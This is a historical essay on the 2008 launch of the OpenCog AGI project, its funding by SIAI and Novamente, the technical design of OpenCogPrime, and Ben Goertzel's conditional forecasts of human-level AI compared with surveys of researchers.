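# The 2008 launch of OpenCog and its expectation of human-level AI within two decades

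## How OpenCog was launched and who paid for it

OpenCog is an open-source software project, begun in January 2008, that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the range of problems a person can, including unfamiliar ones. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started it with Novamente LLC, the software company of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel, who also held the title of director of research at SIAI, led the project. Between 2006 and 2011, he and OpenCog gave several dates by which human-level AGI might arrive.

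Goertzel and his colleagues used "AGI" in contrast to "narrow AI", meaning software that does one kind of job, such as playing chess, and cannot apply its skill to anything else. The term was still new when Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, announced the first academic conference on AGI and hoped it would help AGI take shape as a field of research. According to SIAI's research programme, which a blogger copied out as Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), narrow AI has tests suited to each domain, but AGI has none that researchers generally accept. The institute thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was a poor substitute because an AGI need not imitate people and the test does not measure partial progress well. So there was no agreed way to tell whether the project had reached its target, "human level", when people began attaching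 dates to it.

### From Webmind to Novamente

Goertzel had been trying to build such a system for about a decade. His earlier company, Webmind, ran from 1997 to 2001 and, according to the biography in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, employed more than 120 people as a "thinking-machine company". He founded Novamente in 2001. It was much smaller, with a little over 20 people in September 2008 according to the website Conscious Robots (2008), and it made its money from applications. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel* describes its business as intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds.

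The products drew on the Novamente Cognition Engine, a proprietary AI system that Goertzel meant to develop into an AGI. Parts of it became the first OpenCog code. According to OpenCog's own account, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes, Novamente donated a large body of code and designs dating from 2001 to 2007. Webmind therefore seems to have influenced OpenCog through Goertzel and his ideas, while the software OpenCog inherited comes from the Novamente years.

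### Why SIAI backed it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, says on its website that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that giving such an AI human values would be a serious problem in its own right, and by 2003 the institute had shifted most of its research to that problem.

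Despite this worry, SIAI's declared purpose was still to build AGI, so sponsoring Goertzel was, on paper, close to what it had already decided to do. The mission on its tax filings for 2007 to 2009, as Timelines records it, begins "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". In its research programme, SIAI argued that a shortage of software tools was holding the field back and that useful open-source projects were progressing slowly for lack of money. It proposed to adapt some of these projects, with ethics at the centre of the work, and in a second phase to make the design and engineering of an AGI its main business. The techniques it wanted to pursue included probabilistic logic networks and Moshe Looks's evolutionary program learning, both of which went into OpenCog.

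The institute probably also hoped that OpenCog would win it more support. People had told it that they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, and that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials. One complaint from inside SIAI was that OpenCog had answered the first objection and Professor Goertzel's appointment the second, but neither had made any difference. Later online discussions repeated this complaint.

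### A release in parts

SIAI told its supporters about OpenCog on 28 February 2008, in the Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008). The update described a long-term initiative to give researchers a common platform for writing and combining AI programs. Goertzel would lead it with David Hart, the institute's director of open source projects, and two developers, Joel Pitt and Gustavo Gama, would prepare the first version. SIAI had set no date for that version and was asking for volunteers to join a discussion group. The update gave no date for AGI and warned that early OpenCog software would "fall extremely short of AGI". A few days later, Goertzel and Hart had a paper on the framework in the workshop programme of AGI-08, the Memphis conference that Goertzel had announced the year before.

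According to the developers' messages, the code was released publicly in May 2008. On 18 May, Hart (2008), in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS*, proposed moving it from a server at a firm called Vetta Labs to Launchpad, a public site for open-source projects. He wanted this done by Friday 23 May because Google's summer students were due to start the following Monday. Gama (2008) replied that he had added copyright notices and a licence to the files and then imported the code. Launchpad's *opencog-dev team mailing list archive* dates his first message in the exchange to 20 May. Reference works tend to give the release date as 21 January 2008, which comes from an entry at the very start of the code's revision history. That date is hard to reconcile with an announcement five weeks later that there was no release date. The entry is most likely an early change made on the old server and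 copied to Launchpad with the rest of the history. January 2008 still works as the start of the project, since SIAI began paying developers that month.

In April, Hart (2008) leaned towards releasing OpenCog under the Affero GPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share their changes. He also wanted contributors to share the copyright in their work with SIAI. The institute could then sell or grant other terms to companies, and he named Novamente as one of them. Under this plan, Goertzel's firm would have given its code away but could still have licensed the improved version for closed products.

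The May release was unfinished. On the project's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, OpenCog's developers had promised to release the framework in the second half of 2008, with parts appearing as they were ready. On 6 August, Hart (2008), in *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap*, passed on Goertzel's announcement of OpenCogPrime, an online book containing the design for an AGI. The project's blog, which Open Hub carried, described the design as heavily based on the Novamente Cognition Engine. In late September a developer was still building the installation packages (OpenCog, *Weekly report*, 2008), and the wiki's list of news, which runs into early 2009, has no entry for a finished framework. One person who downloaded the software in November 2009 recalled that much of it looked empty and that, according to comments in the code, Novamente had yet to release the missing pieces, though he said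 things might have improved since.

### Money, staff and students

OpenCog named three sponsors on its wiki. SIAI was the main source of money, and from January 2008 it paid for Gama as a full-time systems engineer and Pitt as a part-time AI developer. Novamente provided the code and was the main source of staff "and other resources". Google supported student programmers through Google Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software during their holidays.

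How much SIAI spent is less clear. Brandon Reinhart went through the institute's tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that it ran a deficit only in 2008. He attributed this to spending left over from 2007, when three large donors gave a total of $323,000. He reported no figure for OpenCog, and he suggested that SIAI break down its programme spending in more detail. In early 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that its full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 and that it spent about $500,000 a year in all. At those salaries, one full-time and one part-time developer would have cost roughly $100,000 a year, which was a substantial sum for SIAI but very little for a project with OpenCog's goal.

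Google's contribution brought in more people, though only for a summer. It paid for eleven students in 2008, some of whom worked on OpenBiomind, a sister project for analysing biological data. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a report by one of the project's own members, picks out four of them:

- Filip Maric rewrote the core of the link parser, the program OpenCog used to work out the grammar of English sentences. His version turned parsing into a logic puzzle of true-or-false statements and handed it to a general-purpose solver. It found the best parses faster than the old method but needed another couple of months of work.
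- Cesar Maracondes, with Pitt as mentor, moved much of the probabilistic reasoning system out of Novamente's proprietary code and into OpenCog. He also helped to get OpenCog running on Apple computers.
- Bhavesh Sanghvi built a graphical interface for OpenBiomind, so that biologists would not have to type commands.
- Paul Cao added a new machine-learning method to OpenBiomind, with results on real biological data that seemed good.

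These are respectable results for a summer, but they are ordinary software engineering. According to the report, this is because the projects that went best were those that had cut a "summer sized" piece out of the whole. The Maracondes project matters most for the launch because a reasoning system central to the AGI plan was still partly confined to Novamente's code after the public release, and a student was moving it out.

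### The end of SIAI's support

The sponsorship depended heavily on Tyler Emerson, SIAI's executive director. Emerson left in early 2009, and on 16 February Michael Vassar introduced himself as president in a letter, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009). Vassar planned more research on the safety of advanced AI, a software tool to help people make consistent forecasts, a survey of expert opinion, and grants for outside scholars. He did not mention OpenCog or Goertzel. Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that the relationship "diminished substantially" with the change of leadership. SIAI then decided that the project no longer fell within its focus. By 2010 its official mission had changed from developing AGI to developing the theory of safe AI. Reinhart's 2011 list of the institute's milestones for 2008 omitted OpenCog.

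SIAI still billed Goertzel as director of research at its conference in October 2009. He gave up the title in 2010 and stayed on as an adviser. Accounts differ on what the title meant. According to the Lifeboat biography, he oversaw the direction of the institute's research division. Goertzel himself wrote that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, that other people ran the rest, and that this was normal in a small start-up. In later online comments, Yudkowsky objected to a description of Goertzel as a former SIAI researcher. He said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from the institute and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had once thought it worthwhile to fund one of Goertzel's projects. When reminded of the title, Yudkowsky was willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part.

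The two men agree more than their tone suggests, since neither claims that Goertzel ran SIAI's research. They disagree about how much the episode mattered. Goertzel's view is more convincing, at least for OpenCog's history, because SIAI paid the first dedicated developers and he called its help instrumental in getting the project started. He tied his title of director of research to the period when SIAI was funding OpenCog, but Timelines dates his appointment to 2007, before the project began.

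Goertzel and SIAI disagreed about whether anyone should build AGI before proving it safe. Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the view, common around SIAI, that advanced AGI without such a proof would very probably end the human race. He had found no careful statement of the argument, so he put one together himself: most possible minds would not care about people; human values are complex and fragile, so a near miss could still be disastrous; and an AGI past a certain level might improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. Goertzel granted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he found the first premise fairly plausible. But he doubted that human values are so fragile, and he expected AGI to reach dangerous levels of intelligence gradually. He also doubted that a proof was possible, because "safe" is hard to define mathematically and any AGI that runs on realistic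 hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, and studying their behavior before deciding the next step. SIAI's side replies that this assumes the early systems will remain stable long enough to be studied, and that the experiment itself is dangerous if one of them can improve itself suddenly. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the speed of that improvement, and Goertzel admitted he could not estimate the odds of a sudden jump. The two sides could still work together in 2008 because both believed OpenCog was far from the point where the disagreement mattered. Their positions have since moved further apart, and MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the problem.

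SIAI's withdrawal left Goertzel with a design but little money. In *what would it take to move rapidly*, from October 2010, Goertzel (2010) looked over the 900 pages he and his colleagues had written about how to build an AGI. He believed he had the software framework and the people for the job, but he lacked proper funding.

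## How the OpenCogPrime design was supposed to produce general intelligence

The 900 pages that Goertzel looked over in 2010 described OpenCogPrime, his design for a human-level AGI. The OpenCog framework is more general. It consists of a shared memory, code for running programs on that memory, and a way to plug in new algorithms. Someone could use it to search medical papers for new hypotheses, or to build an AGI on different principles from Goertzel's. OpenCog's wiki listed some of the main algorithms as plug-ins to the framework, so OpenCogPrime was distinctive mostly in how it combined them.

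The distinction between the OpenCog framework and the OpenCogPrime design matters for the forecasts because the framework could have succeeded completely without bringing human-level AI any closer. Only OpenCogPrime came with an argument that it would lead to human-level AI. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012), which summarised the design under its later name four years after the launch, gives the most compact version of that argument. It takes general intelligence to be "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, using limited resources". The system would pursue its goals through statements of the form "in context C, procedure P will achieve goal G", each with a probability attached. Much of its learning would consist of finding whichever of C, P and G was missing. For instance, a virtual dog wants to please its owner (G), who has said "fetch" with a ball nearby (C), and has to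 find a way of moving that achieves this (P).

### AtomSpace, the shared memory

All of this knowledge was to go into AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) says AtomSpace came from the Novamente Cognition Engine. Its links can join more than two nodes, unlike those in an ordinary network, and can also point to other links, so AtomSpace can store statements about statements. OpenCog calls both nodes and links "Atoms". To record that cats eat mice, the system links a node for the relation "eat" to an ordered list containing a node for "cat" and a node for "mouse". Most nodes would have no English name and would get their meaning only from their links.

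Each Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value gives the probability that a statement is true and the amount of evidence behind that estimate. The attention value gives the Atom's short-term and long-term importance. Goertzel conjectured that this kind of memory would be very powerful for AGI because it would combine the strengths of formal logic and neural networks. A concept such as "cat" would be stored both as a few explicit logical statements and as a wide pattern of weak associations. If the system lost the explicit statements, it could probably rebuild them from the associations.

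### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) were the design's main tool for reasoning about facts. Classical logic works with statements that are either true or false, but nearly everything a robot learns from experience is uncertain. PLN therefore has a formula for each kind of inference that calculates the probability of the conclusion from those of the premises. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) sets out the system at book length and describes its practical application as "still at an early stage".

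The basic inference is deduction: A implies B, B implies C, so A implies C. The strength of "A implies B", written sAB, is the share of As that are also Bs, while sB is the share of all things under consideration that are Bs. The formula is:

sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC)/(1 − sB)

Suppose a robot in a playroom has to estimate what share of the things on a table are red, given that 90% of the things on the table are balls (sAB = 0.9) and 80% of balls are red (sBC = 0.8). Balls make up 30% of all the objects in the room (sB = 0.3), and red things make up 40% (sC = 0.4). The first part of the formula covers the balls on the table: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second part covers the other 10%. Red balls are 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the objects in the room, so 40% − 24% = 16% are red but not balls. Objects that are not balls make up 70% of the total, so about 23% of them are red (0.16/0.7). This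 adds 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.02, so the answer is about 0.74.

The calculation works only if A and C are independent both inside and outside B, meaning that being on the table has nothing to do with being red, either among balls or among everything else. If someone has put all the blue balls on the table, the answer is badly wrong. If the table holds only a twentieth of the room's objects, the same premises allow everything on it to be red, or nothing.

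Goertzel and his co-authors knew this. They also derived the formula by averaging over every possible arrangement of A, B and C that fits the premises, counting each as equally likely. Dependencies cancel out in that average, but a robot operates in one particular world, where people sort their toys. They noted that the formula can be adjusted for a dependency the system knows about, but that an unknown one will make the result inaccurate, which they called "an unavoidable problem". In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), Goertzel gives the same formula and describes its independence assumption as arguably cruder than the assumption behind an alternative formula, which treats concepts as spheres in a space of features. The alternative gives 0.72 for the playroom, so the choice hardly matters in this case. Goertzel also points out that other probabilistic methods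 make independence assumptions that are just as crude or worse.

As a partial safeguard, PLN records how far to trust each estimate. In the book's preferred version, the system might store a 90% chance that, after ten more observations, its estimate will lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Long chains of reasoning remain difficult, however. In *AGI*, his online survey of AGI software, OpenCog developer Linas Vepstas described two general problems with probabilistic reasoning. The number of possible inferences explodes because nothing is strictly false, and after a few steps the uncertainties can compound until the conclusion is worthless. PLN's formulas specify how to carry out an inference, but the system also needs a way to choose which inferences to make.

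### MOSES, ECAN and RelEx

MOSES was the design's main method for learning how to do things. It evolves small programs by scoring a population of candidates on how well they do a job, looking for statistical patterns in the better ones, and using those patterns to generate new candidates. It also rewrites the programs in a standard form, because programs that do the same thing can otherwise look so different that the results from one are little help in judging another. Goertzel reported significant evidence that MOSES did much better than ordinary genetic programming, an older way of evolving programs, on the relevant kinds of problem. He added that its performance on complex and difficult procedures needed further evaluation, and he doubted that its programming language suited fine movements, such as a robot's fingers closing on a cup.

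Economic attention allocation (ECAN) determines what the system processes. It treats attention as a kind of money. Atoms that have helped achieve goals earn more of it, and some of it spreads to associated Atoms. Short-term importance determines which Atoms get processor time, and long-term importance determines which stay in memory. So when the robot is asked to build a tower, memories of earlier towers should gain importance, and PLN can start its search with them instead of going through all the system's knowledge.

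RelEx takes the link parser's grammatical analysis of an English sentence, turns it into more abstract relations, such as who did what to whom, and works out what words like "he" and "it" refer to. Other software then converts the relations into Atoms. People wrote many of the language rules by hand, and Goertzel planned for the system to revise them later from its own experience.

### Cognitive synergy

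Each of these methods can run into a search too large to finish, and none was supposed to produce general intelligence on its own. Goertzel's central claim was that when one method got stuck, the others could help solve the problem. He called this "cognitive synergy" and described it as the "secret sauce" needed to create human-level AGI with existing technology.

His main example is a robot in a preschool trying to predict whether a new visitor is likely to become a regular. PLN lists the rules and facts that might settle the question and estimates, from similar past inferences, how likely each is to help. If none looks promising, the system turns to another process. MOSES, for example, might search for a program that separates the regulars from the other visitors in a list of past visitors. It might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. The new visitor is wearing a tuxedo,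 which the rule does not cover, but PLN can infer that a tuxedo is similar formal dress and that he probably won't return. The system could also invent a new concept or run an internal simulation before PLN tries again.

The handover in the example could help, but it could also spread a mistake. A rule about ties drawn from a handful of visitors may well reflect a coincidence, and PLN can then extend it to tuxedos. Moving knowledge between methods also takes computing time, as Goertzel acknowledged. Synergy therefore requires the help to be reliable and to take less computing time than the search it replaces.

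The forecasts depended on this claim because it made AGI largely an engineering problem. If the known methods would produce general intelligence once they fitted together properly, the remaining work was to finish, connect and tune them, and more money and programmers should bring the date forward. If the claim was false, AGI still required an unknown discovery, and nobody could schedule when that would happen.

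Goertzel supported the claim partly by analogy with the brain, whose parts evolved to work closely together. He also argued that facts, skills, events and goals are so different that a single method would handle them all too inefficiently. These are reasonable arguments for using several methods, but much weaker arguments that these particular methods would fit together, because evolution had a very long time to adjust the parts of the brain to each other. Goertzel listed 14 key claims and thought that a reader who accepted them should probably accept his approach as viable. But he said he had no "ironclad argument" that it would work. The mathematics of the time could not analyse such a complex system, and his team had not built and taught enough of it to provide convincing evidence.

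Other papers were similarly cautious. Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues presented synergy as a "hypothesis" in *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (2011). In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel defined it mathematically, based on how much effort a process needs to get unstuck with and without another process's help. He offered the definition as a "hopeful step" towards proving theorems about synergy and general intelligence, which were still unproved nine years after the launch.

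The design was not tested at large scale, and the early experiments mostly concerned individual parts. According to a project blog post carried on Open Hub, Joel Pitt had tried PLN in OpenCog on "very simple data", inferring indirect associations between words from direct ones. Virtual dogs built in 2007 and 2008 could learn tricks by imitation and respond to simple English, though Goertzel said their intelligence was not close to a real dog's.

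### The ball under the cup

OpenCog's first steps, planned for 2009 to 2011, were meant to produce an agent in a virtual world with roughly the common sense of a young child, at least about that world. In Phase 1, it would hold simple conversations about what it saw and did. In Phase 2, it would also plan and carry out complex tasks.

The sample dialogue for Phase 1 begins with easy requests, such as naming the things on a table and fetching a ball. The human then hides the ball under a red cup, one of three, and moves the cups around. The agent correctly says where the ball is. Another character, Bob, arrives, and the human asks the agent which cup Bob would say the ball is under. The agent replies that it doesn't know, because Bob did not see the human hide the ball. Psychologists give young children similar tests, though the best-known ones are harder because the other person holds a false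 belief rather than just lacking information, as Bob does.

OpenCog did not match each step to a component, but its list of tasks suggests the following division:

1. The virtual-world interface reports the cups, the ball and the act of hiding it, and AtomSpace stores them with their times.
2. PLN works out that the ball moves with the red cup. This requires rules about space and time.
3. The interface records Bob's arrival, which comes after the hiding.
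4. RelEx turns the human's question into relations and identifies "he" as Bob.
5. ECAN brings the hiding of the ball and Bob's arrival back to attention, so that PLN does not have to search the whole memory.
6. PLN infers that Bob was not there, that people generally do not know about things they have not seen or heard of, and that Bob therefore probably does not know where the ball is.
7. A dialogue manager chooses what to say, and a program called NLGen puts it into English.

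OpenCog stated that no AI system could reliably hold such a conversation at the time, but that its software already contained all the ingredients. What remained was "just" some "extending, fine-tuning and integrating". The inverted commas around "just" are OpenCog's own, and the same document lists a great deal of unfinished work:

- **Language output:** there was none at all.
- **Chatty input:** OpenCog had no clean way to take in live chat. RelEx expected full, grammatical sentences and had considerable trouble with short conversational remarks. The sample dialogue includes "Hi there" and "Why not?".
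- **Distributed processing:** the framework could not yet spread its work effectively over several machines, and it lacked a scheduler that would let it respond quickly in conversation.
- **Reasoning:** PLN's basic search procedures were incomplete. Its rules for space and time, and for what other people know, were still to be written.
- **Attention and dialogue:** ECAN was unfinished, and the dialogue manager did not exist.
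- **The body:** the existing code controlled simple virtual pets and needed extending to a humanoid.

Some of this was ordinary programming, but the rules about other people's knowledge were not, since step 6 depends on them and they had to work in situations nobody had anticipated. OpenCog's developers insisted on robust and flexible conversation, not a few examples for a conference, which made the remaining work much harder than "just" suggests. They had not yet specified the tests that would show whether they had succeeded. Vepstas thought OpenCog did more things correctly than any other system he knew, but he still described it as a collection of parts that people could assemble into working systems only "with some considerable difficulty".

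Phase 2 was more ambitious. In its sample dialogue, the agent watches two characters, Bill and Bob, playing catch. The human asks it to use some blocks to show what they are doing, so it builds a stack for each player and moves a small ball back and forth between the stacks. The OpenCog team expected other AI researchers to see this as a dramatic achievement. The team also planned to connect MOSES with PLN in this phase and tune all the methods to work together. Phase 1 had no task for MOSES and included only limited cooperation between methods, mainly ECAN guiding PLN and RelEx. The team could therefore have completed the first half of the plan with the central hypothesis almost untested.

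## What was predicted between 2006 and 2011, and on what conditions

OpenCog's plan for 2009 to 2011 contained no date for human-level AGI. OpenCog called the childlike virtual agent an early step in a longer project. The dates came from Goertzel's talks, blog posts and online comments, and later from the roadmap that OpenCog published in 2011. Goertzel nearly always attached a condition, usually money, and his target varied among human-level AGI, an "AGI toddler" and a "positive Singularity". The Singularity is the point at which self-improving AI makes technology advance too fast for people to follow, and a positive one turns out well for humanity.

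Goertzel's *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* is undated, but it mentions OpenCog, so he wrote it in 2008 or later. The other forecasts are all dated at least by year. For forecasts that depend on funding, the implied years assume that the money arrived immediately.

| Date | Forecast | Condition | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, talk | "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" | "If We Really, Really Try" | 2016 |
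| Early 2007, published talk | "Powerful AGI" quite possibly by 2020 | A concerted effort to fund the field | 2020 |
| Early 2007, same talk | AGI from Novamente in five years | Enough funding, and everything goes right | About 2012 |
| 2007, conference talk | "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity" | "If We Really, Really Try" | 2016 |
| 2008, online comment | Human-level AGI "reasonably likely" in 3–10 years | Adequate funding for OpenCogPrime | 2011–2018 |
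| 2009, conference talk | Seven years left | A real effort | 2016 |
| October 2010, blog post | An AGI toddler in about five years | $25 million in all | About 2015 |
| 2011, roadmap | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | The design is at least roughly correct | 2019–2021 |
| Undated, FAQ | Human-level AGI | No massive funding | 2020–2035 |
| Undated, same FAQ | Adult-level AGI in 3–5 years | Hundreds of millions of dollars, very well spent | 3–5 years after the money |

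### The countdown to 2016

The title of Goertzel's 2006 talk gave a figure of ten years. By SIAI's 2007 conference this had become nine, according to *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. In 2009 he told the same conference that he had seven years left, though the original ten had assumed that people really tried. The magazine *The New Atlantis* (2009) reported that he ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

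All three talks point to 2016, which is odd for a conditional forecast. If the goal was ten years away given a serious effort, and the money for that effort had not come, the date should have slipped by a year every year. Goertzel instead kept the date and reduced the number of years left. The titles were probably meant more to rouse an audience than to be exact, and it would be unfair to treat 2016 as his considered estimate.

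Goertzel admitted that he chose such dates loosely. In a talk published in early 2007, he said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and pointed out that Microsoft could not even tell how long the next version of Windows would take (Goertzel, 2007). He then compared two routes to AGI. He thought copying the workings of the brain was almost sure to succeed eventually, but he expected it to take until around 2040 because neuroscientists understood so little about higher thought. He considered designing an AGI with the methods of computer science riskier, because the designers might not be clever enough, but they would not have to wait for anyone to map the brain. For this route he proposed 2020, a date he had picked "not quite out of a hat" and which had "a nice ring to it".

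### How much money was enough

Goertzel was more careful in 2008, in an online discussion of an essay that Yudkowsky had posted on 27 August. He thought it reasonably likely that the OpenCogPrime design could produce a human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years, but he did not claim to be certain. As far as he could recall, every forecast he had made about his own work had assumed adequate funding. Webmind had been adequately funded for a short time, but Novamente and OpenCogPrime never had been.

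He also estimated how much funding would be adequate. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to establish, with reasonable confidence, whether the design could reach human-level AGI. With care and not too much bad luck, $1.5 million a year might be enough to run the project at full speed and get "amazing results" in as little as three years. He thought volunteers might even finish the project without funding, but that this would be particularly difficult.

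The larger sum would pay for a fair test of the design, which the design could fail, and the smaller one for amazing results, which need not include AGI, so neither was a price for AGI itself. Neither sum was within reach. By SIAI's own account in early 2011, even $1.5 million was about three times its total annual spending.

His most detailed cost estimate came in October 2010, in the blog post where he looked back over his 900 pages. He wanted 33 people, including ten AI programmers, five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines, and five each for robotics and virtual worlds. At an average of $130,000 each, salaries came to $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office brought this to $5 million, or $25 million over five years. Moving the work to Brazil or China would halve the cost, and hiring fewer Americans could bring it down to $10 million. He expected the project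 to produce an AGI toddler, perhaps in three years and perhaps in seven or eight. He thought that going from the toddler to something like a prize-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he did not estimate the cost of that step. In the FAQ, he put the cost of a prototype robot toddler at a few million dollars and that of an adult mind at hundreds of millions, both in 3 to 5 years.

Goertzel's progress reports fit his complaint about money. In early 2007 he described the Novamente system as maybe 40% implemented, with three people working on it full time. In October 2010 he estimated that OpenCog implemented maybe 40% of his design, depending on how one measured it. The two designs were similar but not identical, and part of the intervening time had gone into moving old code to a new codebase, so the figures do not prove that the project made no progress. They suggest that "percentage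 implemented" was a poor measure of how much work remained. Goertzel himself said that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of what a brain can do, and that his team had largely built the parts that Novamente's customers needed.

### The 2011 roadmap

OpenCog's roadmap covered 2011 to 2023 and, in OpenCog's words, went "all the way from here to advanced human-level AGI". It had six stages:

- 2011–2012: a virtual character with "toddler-level" intelligence that holds simple conversations in English, asks questions when it does not understand an instruction, and works out how things are related without seeing them directly. OpenCog would also connect to DeSTIN, a system for recognising objects and events in images and video, and reach version 1.0.
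- 2013–2014: a complete "proto-AGI mind". Several agents would share what they had learned, and OpenCog would control humanoid robots in a laboratory, improve its language from experience, and answer questions from a large body of knowledge. The team also hoped to see OpenCog used in advanced AI courses at six or more universities.
- 2015–2016: virtual agents that pick up language and knowledge from people, robots that work outside the laboratory, and reasoning that combines research papers with scientific data. First experiments with running laboratory equipment and proving mathematical theorems.
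- 2017–2018: "AGI experts". One would run a small molecular biology laboratory alone, designing the experiments, operating the equipment and writing up the results in English. Another would be a household robot, and a third a virtual assistant that accompanies its employer online.
- 2019–2021: "Full-On Human Level AGI". The team would merge the experts into a single system, teach it programming so that it could improve parts of itself, and consult SIAI on whether its goals would remain stable when it did.
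- 2021–2023: more extensive self-improvement, tried out first in constrained environments, with further study of the risks.

The hardest step in OpenCog's plan comes before the human-level AI stage of 2019–2021. In 2015–2016 OpenCog would make its first attempts to control a gene sequencer, and by 2018 it would be working as a scientist without human help. A system that could do this would already meet many people's idea of human-level AI, at least in one field. The 2019–2021 stage mainly joins such systems together, and OpenCog listed no test for whether the result was at human level. The first stage also looks much like the goal of the earlier plan, a virtual agent with a young child's common sense by 2011.

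OpenCog attached three caveats to its timeline. First, its several funders had their own aims, so some tasks would be done sooner or later than planned. Second, the schedule was meant to balance ambition with realism, and more funding could speed it up "somewhat", though nobody had put much effort into estimating by how much. Third, the timeline depended on the design in the 900-page manuscript *Building Better Minds* being at least approximately correct. If its ideas were "profoundly incorrect or incomplete", the team might have to revise and extend the timeline substantially.

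The second caveat departs from Goertzel's position in 2008, when he said that all his forecasts assumed adequate funding. Here, extra money would only bring forward a schedule that the team already meant to follow. In October 2010 he had expected to pay for a handful of full-time people for two years. The roadmap is bolder than the FAQ. Both give dates that don't depend on massive new funding, but the roadmap's dates fall at the very start of the FAQ's range of 2020 to 2035. The roadmap makes more sense as a plan that assumes each stage works than as the project's best guess.

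### What other AGI researchers expected

In March 2009 Goertzel, Ted Goertzel and the risk researcher Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the field's conference in Washington, about when they expected human-level AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described eleven of them as academics, including six PhD students. The rest included lead researchers at independent AI organisations and technology companies, two researchers at large corporations and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

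Respondents to the questionnaire estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (about nine years old), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing people altogether. For each, they gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would reach it. They answered once assuming existing funding and once assuming an extra $100 billion a year, which a typo changed to $1 billion in some places.

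The median respondent gave a machine a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for the Nobel milestone. Respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, and some thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science because the machine would have to hide its strengths and fake human failings. One respondent, in a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), read from the published chart that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 10 to 20 years, against 38% for the third-grade milestone, a difference of about one person among the 21 respondents.

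Some respondents shared Goertzel's optimism, but he expected human-level AGI much sooner than most of them. In 2008 he had thought it reasonably likely within 3 to 10 years, given adequate funding, while the median respondent gave the Turing test an even chance of being passed by 2040. The respondents were likely to favor early dates, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to attend a conference about it. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The respondents may also know the most about the problem, so their optimism deserves some weight. The survey was on paper and not anonymous, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists its response rate as unknown.

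Other groups gave later dates. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Goertzel and his co-authors cited this poll and wrote that their own results agreed with it "in broad terms", which is hard to accept when 82% of respondents did not expect this within 50 years. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 at an AGI conference and 2050 among the 100 most-cited AI authors. The ten-year gap between these two groups is surprisingly small, though only 29 of the 100 authors replied.

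The AGI-09 respondents mostly disagreed with the idea behind Goertzel's conditions, that more money would bring human-level AI much sooner. Assuming $100 billion in extra funding changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some feared that massive funding would slow the field by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full paper on the survey, reported that respondents were most sceptical of funding concentrated in a few approaches. Their doubts about $100 billion don't necessarily apply to a request for $5 million a year, and several favoured modest grants to a range of groups. A majority preferred designs that combine several methods, as Goertzel's did.

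### The criticism at the time

Yudkowsky's essay of August 2008 attacked a style of AI design without naming OpenCog. He argued that people think they know how minds work because they live inside one. They draw boxes with labels such as "knowledge" or "creativity", join them with arrows, and do not notice that their own brains supply the meanings, while a computer gets only the labels. Someone who wants a chess program can talk about "good moves", but has no design until they know how to search through the possible moves and replies. He advised investors to ask what a proposed AI would do, and why it would work, without letting the designer point to human beings as the example.

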